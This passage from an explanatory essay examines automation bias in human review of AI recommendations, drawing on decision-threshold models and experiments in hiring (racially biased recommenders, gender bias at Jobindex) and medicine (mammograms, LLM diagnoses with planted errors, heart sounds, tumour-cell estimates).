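The first row needs a qualification because "All content types" was the same default for everyone and contained no information about individual participants, whereas a recommendation to reject a particular insurance claim contains information about that claim. If the software is good, a sensible assessor should follow its recommendations more often than not. A rise in agreement after an office introduces recommendations could therefore reflect assessors learning from them, the influence of the default, or both.

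The second row has the most direct evidence. In the annotation experiment, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took more effort, and annotation is much more like working at a review screen than responding to a cookie banner is. An office may have a good reason to ask for a written explanation of each rejection, such as wanting to learn from it, but asking for one may still discourage rejections.

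Ranking is also relevant to review work because social media companies employ their own reviewers. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that software decides which posts look suspicious, and which of those to remove at once or pass to a human moderator. Even when reviewers see every case, the order can matter. If the software puts the cases it considers riskiest at the top, a reviewer opens them expecting to find something wrong, and reaches the bottom of the list when she is tired or about to go home. This is plausible but would need testing.

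Repeated prompts are the simplest part of the comparison. A programmer who has approved forty harmless commands from a coding agent has little reason to read the forty-first closely, and programmers already compare these prompts to cookie banners. Unlike a cookie banner, which repeats the same question, each prompt may concern a different command.

The last row concerns blame. If a social media user complains about what she saw, the company can point to a setting she never changed, just as an employer can answer a rejected applicant's complaint by pointing to the recruiter who clicked "confirm". In both cases the record shows a free choice by a named person and leaves out the design of the screen. That person can then become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the outcome of a system they had little control over.

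### A recommendation that is costly to leave

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky action. For a doctor, ordering a test might be safe and skipping it risky. She and the algorithm each have some information the other lacks. She and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, except that she suffers an extra loss when she goes against a recommendation and is wrong.

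Let c₁ be the cost of an unnecessary test and c₂ the cost of a missed disease. Without a recommendation, the doctor should skip the test only if the chance of disease is at most

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose that c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4. She then orders a test whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. Now the algorithm recommends a test, and the doctor expects an extra cost Δ if she skips it and the patient turns out to be ill. Her threshold becomes

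c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If Δ is 5, this is 10%. The doctor now tests a patient whose chance of disease, given the recommendation, is 15%, even though the test isn't worthwhile by the standard she shares with the designer. The recommendation helps her by giving her information about the patient, but it also moves her threshold, which makes her decisions worse.

A simpler version, as an illustration, treats all errors alike. Any error costs the reviewer 1, and an error that she makes by overriding costs a further D. Let q be the chance that the machine is wrong. Accepting its output costs her q on average, and overriding it costs (1 − q) × (1 + D). She therefore overrides only if

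q > (1 + D) / (2 + D)

| Extra cost of a wrong override (D) | She overrides only if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 8 | 90% |

Suppose D is 2 and the reviewer has 100 cases in which she correctly puts the chance of a machine error at 60%. She accepts them all, which leaves 60 errors, whereas overriding them all would leave 40.

This reviewer accepts output that she thinks is probably wrong. A course on automation bias would not help her, because she doesn't trust the machine too much. If she judges the chance of error accurately, more than three quarters of her overrides are right, and a manager who checked only those might conclude that the review step was working well.

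McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra penalty. One is the institution. A doctor who departs from a standard recommendation and harms a patient may face a malpractice suit, and a manager who hires someone against the software's advice has more to explain if the new employee performs badly. Wrongly following a recommendation usually carries a smaller penalty. A manager who wrongly follows a recommendation to reject an applicant faces almost no consequences, because nobody sees how well the applicant would have done.

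The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, an error they make by departing from it feels like a loss, while an error they avoid by departing from it feels like a gain. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, D is 1 and the threshold is 67%, even if nobody is blamed for errors.

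McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty for every deviation, whether right or wrong. Requiring a written reason for rejecting imposes such a penalty. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and the form a penalty of d, the reviewer overrides only if the probability q that the machine is wrong exceeds (1 + d) / 2. When d is 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%. When d is 1, she never gains by overriding, even if she is certain that the machine is wrong.

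In the model, a recommendation can be worse than none. The proposed remedies are to give the distorting recommendation less often and to give none when the algorithm is unsure. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with a suitable "don't know" option, decisions can on average be at least as good as those of the person or the machine alone, as long as the "don't know" adds no penalty of its own. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) distinguishes people who comply with a recommendation from people who ignore it and would have made the same decision anyway. An employer can't easily tell these two apart if it always shows a recommendation, which is another reason to withhold some.

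The model is theoretical and assumes that reviewers judge probabilities well, interpret the recommendation correctly, and want the same thing as the designer. McLaughlin and Spiess concede that if a reviewer's standards are poor, a penalty for deviating from the recommendation could improve her decisions.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that recommendations move a threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared interfaces with and without recommendations in a 20-trial experiment. Performance was about equal, but people without recommendations kept to a cautious standard of evidence, while recommendations acted as a "moving anchor" that could shift people's standard as they watched the system. The paper calls for larger samples. It also doesn't show that fear of blame caused the shift, since people may have been learning how far to trust the system.

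### Where reviewers differ from social media users

Defaults may affect professional reviewers less than they affected the participants in Ofcom's experiment. A person who signs up for a social network wants to get to the feed, and many of the participants probably didn't care which setting they had. Reviewers are paid to be attentive and may have to answer for their decisions. A radiologist also has training, a professional reputation and often a firm opinion about the scan, so she may be more like the Windows user who downloads Chrome instead of using the default browser.

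Accountability could also work the other way, because its effect depends on which decisions are investigated. If an employer investigates every wrong override but no wrong acceptances, making reviewers more accountable raises D. If it investigates both equally, D falls towards zero. This may help explain why experiments on accountability have had such mixed results, although the simulator studies were not designed to test this explanation. The law could even lead to screens that favour rejection. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that European oversight rules may give software providers a reason to encourage too many overrides.

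The screen designers' motives differ more sharply. A social media company makes its feed endless because it wants people to stay, whereas an employer wants the reviewer to finish the case and open the next one. Infinite scroll is therefore a poor comparison for a review screen, and Amazon's one-click ordering is a better one. Amazon removed the steps between wanting something and buying it. Shoppers liked the convenience, but Sobolev and Lesic note that it can also lead people to buy things they don't need. They mention that extra decision points before a transaction have helped online banking customers.

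An employer that slows its reviewers down in this way has to pay for the extra time, which limits how much a better screen can achieve. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes how decision-makers who have reached their capacity respond less to new information because they can no longer act on it. A hurried caseworker still won't have time to read the file, even if the buttons are presented more fairly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

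Ibrahim and colleagues judge a design by its effects rather than the designer's intentions, which are hard to establish. By that standard, a screen that makes reviewers accept wrong outputs is harmful even though employers aren't trying to manipulate anyone, and even if its designer only wanted to save time. Article 25 doesn't protect an assessor at an insurance company, because it covers users of online platforms.

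The biggest difference is who gets hurt. A social media user who keeps a bad default mostly bears the consequences herself, but when a reviewer accepts a wrong output, the consequences fall on an applicant, a patient or a claimant who never saw the screen. Research on dark patterns has largely concerned harm to the person who clicks, and Ibrahim and colleagues' model contains only one user and one AI system. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly criticises research on human oversight for usually centring on the operator. Even if the reviewer chose freely, that does not justify the outcome for the claimant, because she did not make the choice.

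It also makes friction more powerful. Extending the example of the written form, suppose that the reviewer feels only a share s of the cost of an error, while she bears the whole cost d of filling in the form. She then overrides only if

q > 1/2 + d / (2s)

If d is 0.1 and the reviewer feels the full harm of an error, the threshold is 55%. If she feels a fifth of it, the threshold is 75%. If she feels a tenth, the threshold is 100%, and she gains nothing by overriding even a recommendation she knows is wrong. Many reviewers care about the people in their files, and their s may be close to 1 whatever their employer rewards. The same form may therefore barely affect one reviewer's decisions and stop another from overriding at all.

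## Recruiters working with a racially biased recommender

In a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), who cite that survey in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether human reviewers would resist recommendations that favour one race.

### Choosing three candidates out of five

The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, recruited 575 US adults through the survey platform Prolific and got usable data from 528. Most participants said they had some experience of hiring or managing staff, but not all were recruiters. The experiment covered 16 occupations. Eight, such as nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the other eight, such as housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

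Each participant reviewed four shortlists. For each one, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, then chose three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men, and four of the five were qualified. Two of the qualified men were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated race. The fifth man's CV was written for a different job, and including him helped hide the purpose of the experiment. The researchers discarded every decision that included him because choosing him showed that the participant wasn't paying attention.

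To make the other four equally qualified, the researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories per occupation, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. Each history got only about five ratings, so small differences probably remain.

The first shortlist came without advice. On the other three, which appeared in random order, every candidate had a green tick or a red cross. The instructions attributed these marks to an AI model, but the researchers had set them in advance:

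- On the neutral shortlist, one White and one non-White candidate had a tick.
- On the severely biased shortlist, both candidates of one race had a tick and nobody else did.
- On the moderately biased shortlist, the ticks favoured one race at a rate taken from real software.

Wilson and colleagues found that rate by having three language models match thousands of CVs to the job descriptions and counting whose CVs came in the top 10%. In the better-paid jobs, White candidates took 83.5% of these places when compared with Black candidates, 76.5% with Asian candidates and 61% with Hispanic candidates. Some participants saw recommendations that favoured non-White candidates at those same rates.

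The table gives the estimated chance that White candidates got two of the three interviews.

| Who the ticks favoured | Better-paid jobs | Lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| One of each | 49% | 54% |
| No advice shown | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. In the better-paid jobs, for example, the advice favoured White candidates 74% of the time on average and participants did so 75% of the time. Participants measurably resisted only severe bias, and only slightly. Three of the comparisons between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice were not statistically significant,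 so the trend down the table is more reliable than any single row.

### What the 90% figure measures

According to the University of Washington's news item about the experiment, choices followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time under severe bias. This figure is the estimated probability that a participant chose two White men and one non-White man for a better-paid job when only the White men had ticks, not the share of recommendations that people accepted. In the reverse condition, the probability of choosing two non-White men was 91%. Because everyone had to choose three of the four qualified men, the split was always two to one, and someone choosing at random would favour White candidates half the time.

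The same figures give each candidate's chance of an interview, which is easier to interpret. If 90.4% of the choices include two White men and the rest include one, each White candidate has a 95% chance and each non-White candidate a 55% chance. Without advice, all four have a chance of about 75%. A non-White candidate's chance is 58% of a White candidate's under severe bias, and 71% under moderate bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, mention a rule of thumb from US employment regulators that treats a ratio below 80% as unacceptable. The effect is smaller than "90%" suggests, but it would still be a serious problem for an employer.

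### The association test and participants' own views

The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take a five-minute implicit association test before screening CVs and others take it afterwards. In this kind of test, people sort faces or names, together with words such as "capable" and "unskilled", by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. Researchers take faster sorting when White faces share a key with "capable" as a sign that the person associates the two.

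Participants who screened first favoured White candidates more for better-paid jobs than for lower-paid ones. Taking the test first reduced or reversed this difference (p = 0.006). For better-paid jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For Asian candidates, the change came from a 12.6% fall in preference for them in lower-paid jobs, which makes the choices less stereotypical but does not help Asian applicants. No pairwise comparison was significant, so none of these individual figures is reliable.

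The university's news item says that bias dropped 13% when participants began with the test. That overstates the result and leaves unclear which bias changed. The significant result concerns the status of the job, regardless of what the tool recommended. Wilson and colleagues also checked whether taking the test first changed how participants responded to the different kinds of advice, and found no significant effect (p = 0.058, or 0.62 when they also took job status into account). The test may have made participants' choices a little less stereotypical without making them better at resisting a biased tool.

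Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their choices, and neither did their stated beliefs about race and status, their hiring experience or their familiarity with AI in hiring. In one exploratory analysis, the recommendations, alone and in combination with job status, accounted for 91% of the variation the statistical model explained, while hiring experience accounted for 0.5%.

Participants' opinions of the advice mattered somewhat more. About 8% called its quality poor, yet even they were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for better-paid jobs when only non-White candidates had ticks. About 15% said the recommendations were not important to their decisions. This group's choices shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, with White men recommended for the better-paid jobs and non-White men for the others, but by 49.3% when it went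 against those stereotypes.

Kyra Wilson told the university that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious". But both kinds of shortlist looked equally lopsided on the screen, with two ticks for one race and none for the other. Participants may have recognised only the kind of discrimination they had heard of. This result needs to be replicated, because it comes from perhaps twenty people per condition, and the researchers asked them about the advice only once, after they had seen all of it.

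### Professionals with preferences of their own

The largest test with professionals found much less deference. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers worked for the European Commission, whose AI law relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination.

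The researchers first had 528 members of the public, who would serve as the applicants, add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained two versions of a model to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" version, which used gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" version used neither attribute.

The professionals first stated what kind of applicant they preferred. They then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the fair model, the generic model or neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

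This warning had no visible effect. Participants who received it followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one, and neither group followed its model very often. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to the algorithm.

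Yet the advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without it, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women.

Even when the generic model's recommendation was clear, people overrode it around 45% of the time, yet they still absorbed its bias. The model shifted their choices by a few percentage points, always in the same direction, and this added up over 5,724 choices. An auditor could easily have mistaken the high override rate for vigilance.

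Professionals who said they preferred men chose more men, and this link was equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no model. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that people might use even fair advice as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this. The effects of the advice and the preferences seem to have simply added together. If so, replacing a biased tool with a fair one removes the bias the tool adds but not the reviewer's own.

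In later interviews with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The interviewees were volunteers, not a representative sample, but the request for feedback is reasonable because recruiters can't learn when to distrust a tool if nobody tells them how their choices turned out.

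### Warnings, responsibility and a dashboard with errors

An Austrian experiment tested whether instructions could make people check more. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave 93 participants (90% full-time students) a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, and did this for two jobs.

The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it had not recognised their academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by clicking through from the opening screen to an applicant's profile.

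One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the ratings. A third read that European law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. Some participants saw one overall percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

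Participants who saw the error warning checked more and had a higher opinion of their own decisions. Those who saw the responsibility notice said they felt more responsible than the others did, but they did not check more. Mosier's pilots had responded to accountability in much the same way. Participants who were shown a single percentage spent less time on that screen, presumably because there was less to read.

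Participants who opened more profile pages chose more of the suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.42 for the two jobs. This doesn't prove that checking improved their choices, because people who are good at the task may also check more. It is also unclear how much the warning would help against discrimination, because it worked by sending people to a page where they could see the mistake, such as a missing qualification. The European professionals got a warning about discrimination but had no such page to consult.

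### From the experiments to real recruiters

The American experiment measured how people break ties. Participants had to leave out one of four equally good candidates, and the ticks gave them a reason to choose. Someone who used the advice only when she had no preference would have reproduced all of the bias. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would follow a tool that recommended a weaker White candidate over a stronger Black one, because equal qualifications removed the cue that would have exposed the error. The unqualified fifth man doesn't test this either, since the advice about him was always right. Recruiters would probably catch some errors of this kind on real shortlists, which contain some obvious differences in quality but also plenty of near-ties.

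Other features of the experiment could have shifted the result in either direction. Participants received $8.65 whatever they chose and would never meet the people they hired, so they had little reason to resist the advice. But they showed no racial preference of their own, whereas in a 2004 field experiment, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often. The participants may have been fairer than those employers or guessed that someone was watching. A recruiter who starts with a preference could amplify a tool's bias or partly cancel it.

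Professional experience offers no clear protection. Kaya and Bogers cite one study in which recruiters trusted a human expert's recommendations more than an AI's. They cite another in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when working with a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

Kaya and Bogers also provide a rare record of recruiters doing their ordinary work. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The measure is a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means parity.

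| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no human choice | 0.71 |
| Contacted from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Found by recruiters who then searched for themselves | 0.88 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |

The first three rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies. These recruiters reduced the software's bias when they chose from its list, and reduced it further when they searched for other candidates. That is a much better result than the American one, perhaps because the tasks differed. A Jobindex recruiter looks at about 106 CVs per vacancy and can add anyone in the database, whereas Wilson's participants had five CVs and four minutes.

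The Danish study concerns gender, not race, and the recruiters chose when to use the list, so the last row may reflect a different kind of vacancy. The measure also compares women with men across the whole database, so part of the gap could come from the mix of jobs on offer. Still, Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters may have reduced the bias without noticing it, simply by doing some of the work independently.

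### Why one shortlist can't show discrimination

People seem to rely less on biased advice once they notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues report this finding from *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in which 260 participants worked with recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates. But a recruiter looking at a single shortlist can see very little evidence of bias.

Suppose a fair tool would favour White candidates on 50 of every 100 shortlists of equally good people, and a recruiter's tool does so on 74. Bias accounts for 24 of those 74 results, and the other 50 would have happened anyway. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the two groups, so even if the recruiter knew the exact figures, she wouldn't know which shortlists to change.

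A recruiter could in principle keep a tally of the tool's recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this bias with a conventional statistical test, she would need about 30 shortlists. If the tool favoured White candidates on only 55 shortlists out of 100, she would need nearly 800. Severe bias would show up sooner. A fair tool that picked two of four candidates at random would pick both White men one time in six, so five such results in a row would be very suspicious. Wilson's participants each saw only one severely biased shortlist.

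These numbers assume that the candidates are equally good. In a real office they never are, so each result has a possible innocent explanation, such as an extra year of experience or a better degree. The cases are also spread among colleagues, and the recruiter may not know anyone's race or gender. Hiding that information, as Jobindex does, makes it harder for her to discriminate but also harder to see that the software does. Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names and then combine the results month by month.

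A catch rate can't measure this kind of bias either, because it requires outputs that are individually wrong, and any three of Wilson's four qualified men make a defensible shortlist. For the same reason, an employer can't test recruiters by planting a single discriminatory output. It could instead show different recruiters the same CVs under different names, with the same advice attached, and compare how often each version gets an interview.

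Outside such a test, seeing the pattern requires records of many decisions, which usually only the employer or the software vendor has. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, and also examine the overrides, since reviewers have their own biases. According to Wilson and colleagues, outside audits of hiring software are very rare, and vendors' statements about fairness are often vague.

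## Doctors given wrong diagnoses by an AI

A medical case usually has wrong answers, unlike a shortlist of equally good candidates, so researchers can attach a wrong diagnosis to a case and count how many doctors accept it. Most of the doctors in these experiments also do this work for a living, whereas most research on automation bias uses students and crowd workers.

### Heart tracings and mammograms

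Doctors used fallible software long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2004 experiment in which experienced doctors failed to overrule 33% to 48% of the wrong advice they got on mammograms.

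*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results of the best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

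| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so testing these radiologists only with correct suggestions would have made the three groups look equally good.

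### A language model with planted errors

Unlike a system that only gives a rating on a scale, a language model can write a fluent argument for the wrong disease. Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues tested how doctors cope with such arguments in a randomised trial between June and August 2025. They report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

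The 44 participants were doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case as well as the usual reference works. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to 22 of the doctors, and into none of those given to the other 22. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

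Three other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
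| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those doctors, their loss on the cases with errors was about 40 points. This is a rough estimate because doctors who consult the advice may differ from those who don't.

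Wrong AI diagnoses still had a large effect on doctors who had taken 20 hours of training, part of it on evaluating a model's output. The trial can't show whether training helps, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

### A traffic light next to the advice

The same researchers then tried changing the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups got planted errors in three of six cases, and only one group got the "nudge".

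The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Next to each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured light. To set the light, the researchers had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, rate their confidence in the recommendation, and averaged the ratings. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for this trial, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

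Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). The interval includes both a trivial benefit and a very large one. The two trials don't show how much of the 14-point loss in the earlier one the nudge would recover, because they used different versions of ChatGPT and the later trial had no group with error-free advice.

"Nudge" is also a slightly misleading name, because a red light gives doctors new information: this particular recommendation is more doubtful than usual. Moving a default changes what people do without giving them any new information about their options. The doctors may have thought harder about the cases, or they may have just followed a better system. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same doctors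 got both.

In this trial, people inserted the errors into the advice, and other models may find such errors fairly easy to spot. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may well share it, and one of the three raters here was the model that had written the advice. If they do, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light. The flight simulator students had the same problem when they stopped watching the gauges because the aid was silent.

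### Heart sounds and an AI that gets worse

In both of Qazi's trials, the advice was about as bad at the end as at the beginning. But real software can get worse, for instance when a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a decline.

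Forty-eight German-speaking participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still working under supervision. An AI also classified each sound. The instructions said it had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell in steps.

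| Sounds | AI correct | Participants correct, with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.3% |

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

When the AI was most accurate, participants overrode so many of its correct answers that they did worse than it would have done alone. They also did worse than they would have done without the AI when it was least accurate, because they accepted too many of its wrong answers. In the last block every answer from the AI was wrong, so participants' 58.3% accuracy is also the share of its errors that they caught. Tossing a coin would have scored 50%, since there were only two possible answers.

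By the end, the AI had been wrong on 20 of 40 sounds, including the last ten. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

Participants' trust in the AI fell a little, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, but their confidence in themselves also fell, from 3.39 to 3.04. Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. Even their confidence in that first answer fell, although their first answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants question their own judgment before they questioned the AI.

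### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

These large effects are hard to reconcile with an experiment on pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen, for a total of 560 assisted assessments. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images in each round.

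The AI was real, and it detected cells very accurately in about half of the images. It had substantial error rates on the others because some came from different datasets than the one it was trained on.

The researchers measured automation bias and anchoring separately. For automation bias, they used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a common method of DNA sequencing. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of this threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments, the expert had been on the opposite side from the AI two weeks earlier and switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in the other 38. The automation bias rate is therefore 38 out of 560, or about 7%.

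Some of those 38 may not have been caused by the AI. An expert who estimates 24% might well say 27% two weeks later without the AI, and if the AI's estimate also happened to be on the wrong side, the change would count as automation bias. A second group who judged the images twice without the AI would show how often this happens.

Anchoring doesn't depend on any threshold. Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much weight experts gave to each number in their final answers, and found 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own earlier one. For two images that an expert had judged alike when alone, an AI estimate ten points higher was associated with a final answer 4.4 points higher.

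Moving towards the AI's estimate can be sensible, just as it makes sense to average your estimate with that of an independent adviser who is about as good as you are. Overall, the AI did bring the experts closer to the truth. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts moved less when the AI's advice was poor, so they partly recognised bad advice, but they still followed it to some extent.

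Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgment, which was 19 times in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. But it raised the weight they gave the AI's number from 0.41 to 0.48. When experts gave up a correct judgment, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to be sure of this difference, and a ten-second countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of patients.

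Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as in the mammography experiment. Schlicker and colleagues found no such difference, although few of their participants had much experience.

### How 7% and 60 points can both be true

Inexperienced radiologists lost 60 percentage points of accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while pathologists gave up a correct judgment in only 7% of assessments. Most of this gap arises because the 60 points concern only images with a wrong suggestion, whereas the 7% is a share of all assessments. Those include assessments where the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start, neither of which can count as automation bias as Rosbach and colleagues define it.

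To see how much this matters, let w be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, r the share of those in which the doctor would have been right alone, and s the share of those in which the doctor gives in. The share of all cases that the AI spoils is then

w × r × s

Suppose doctors working alone would be right in 70% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, but accept the AI's wrong diagnosis half of the time when they see it.

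| AI wrong in | Correct judgments given up, out of all cases |
|---|---|
| 30% of cases | 10.5% |
| 20% of cases | 7% |
| 2% of cases | 0.7% |

The doctors are equally deferential in every row. The numbers are invented, so they show only that a 7% rate is compatible with the pathologists deferring half the time, not that they did.

Losses on the cases with wrong suggestions can also be converted into losses over all cases. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the 40 mammograms, so the inexperienced radiologists' loss of 60 points on those comes to 18 points over the whole set. The very experienced radiologists' loss comes to 11 points. In Qazi's first trial, a loss of 28 points on half of the cases comes to the 14 points that the researchers reported. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of other medical fields in which doctors gave up correct judgments in 6% to 11% of cases. Measured over all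 cases, the studies' results are much closer together than they first appear.

The rest of the gap comes from the tasks. A radiologist is wrong even if she picks a BI-RADS category next to the right one. If the AI pulls a pathologist's estimate from 60% to 75% tumour cells, the error is considerable, but it doesn't count towards the 7% because both estimates are above the 25% line. The pathology figure also counts only correct judgments that changed, whereas the mammography figure compares accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so it includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones.

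A hospital needs both figures. The share of all cases measures how much harm results from doctors working with the AI at its current error rate, and it can be small just because the AI is rarely wrong. To know whether doctors would protect patients if the AI malfunctioned, the hospital needs the catch rate, which it can't calculate from an overall figure of 7% alone.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

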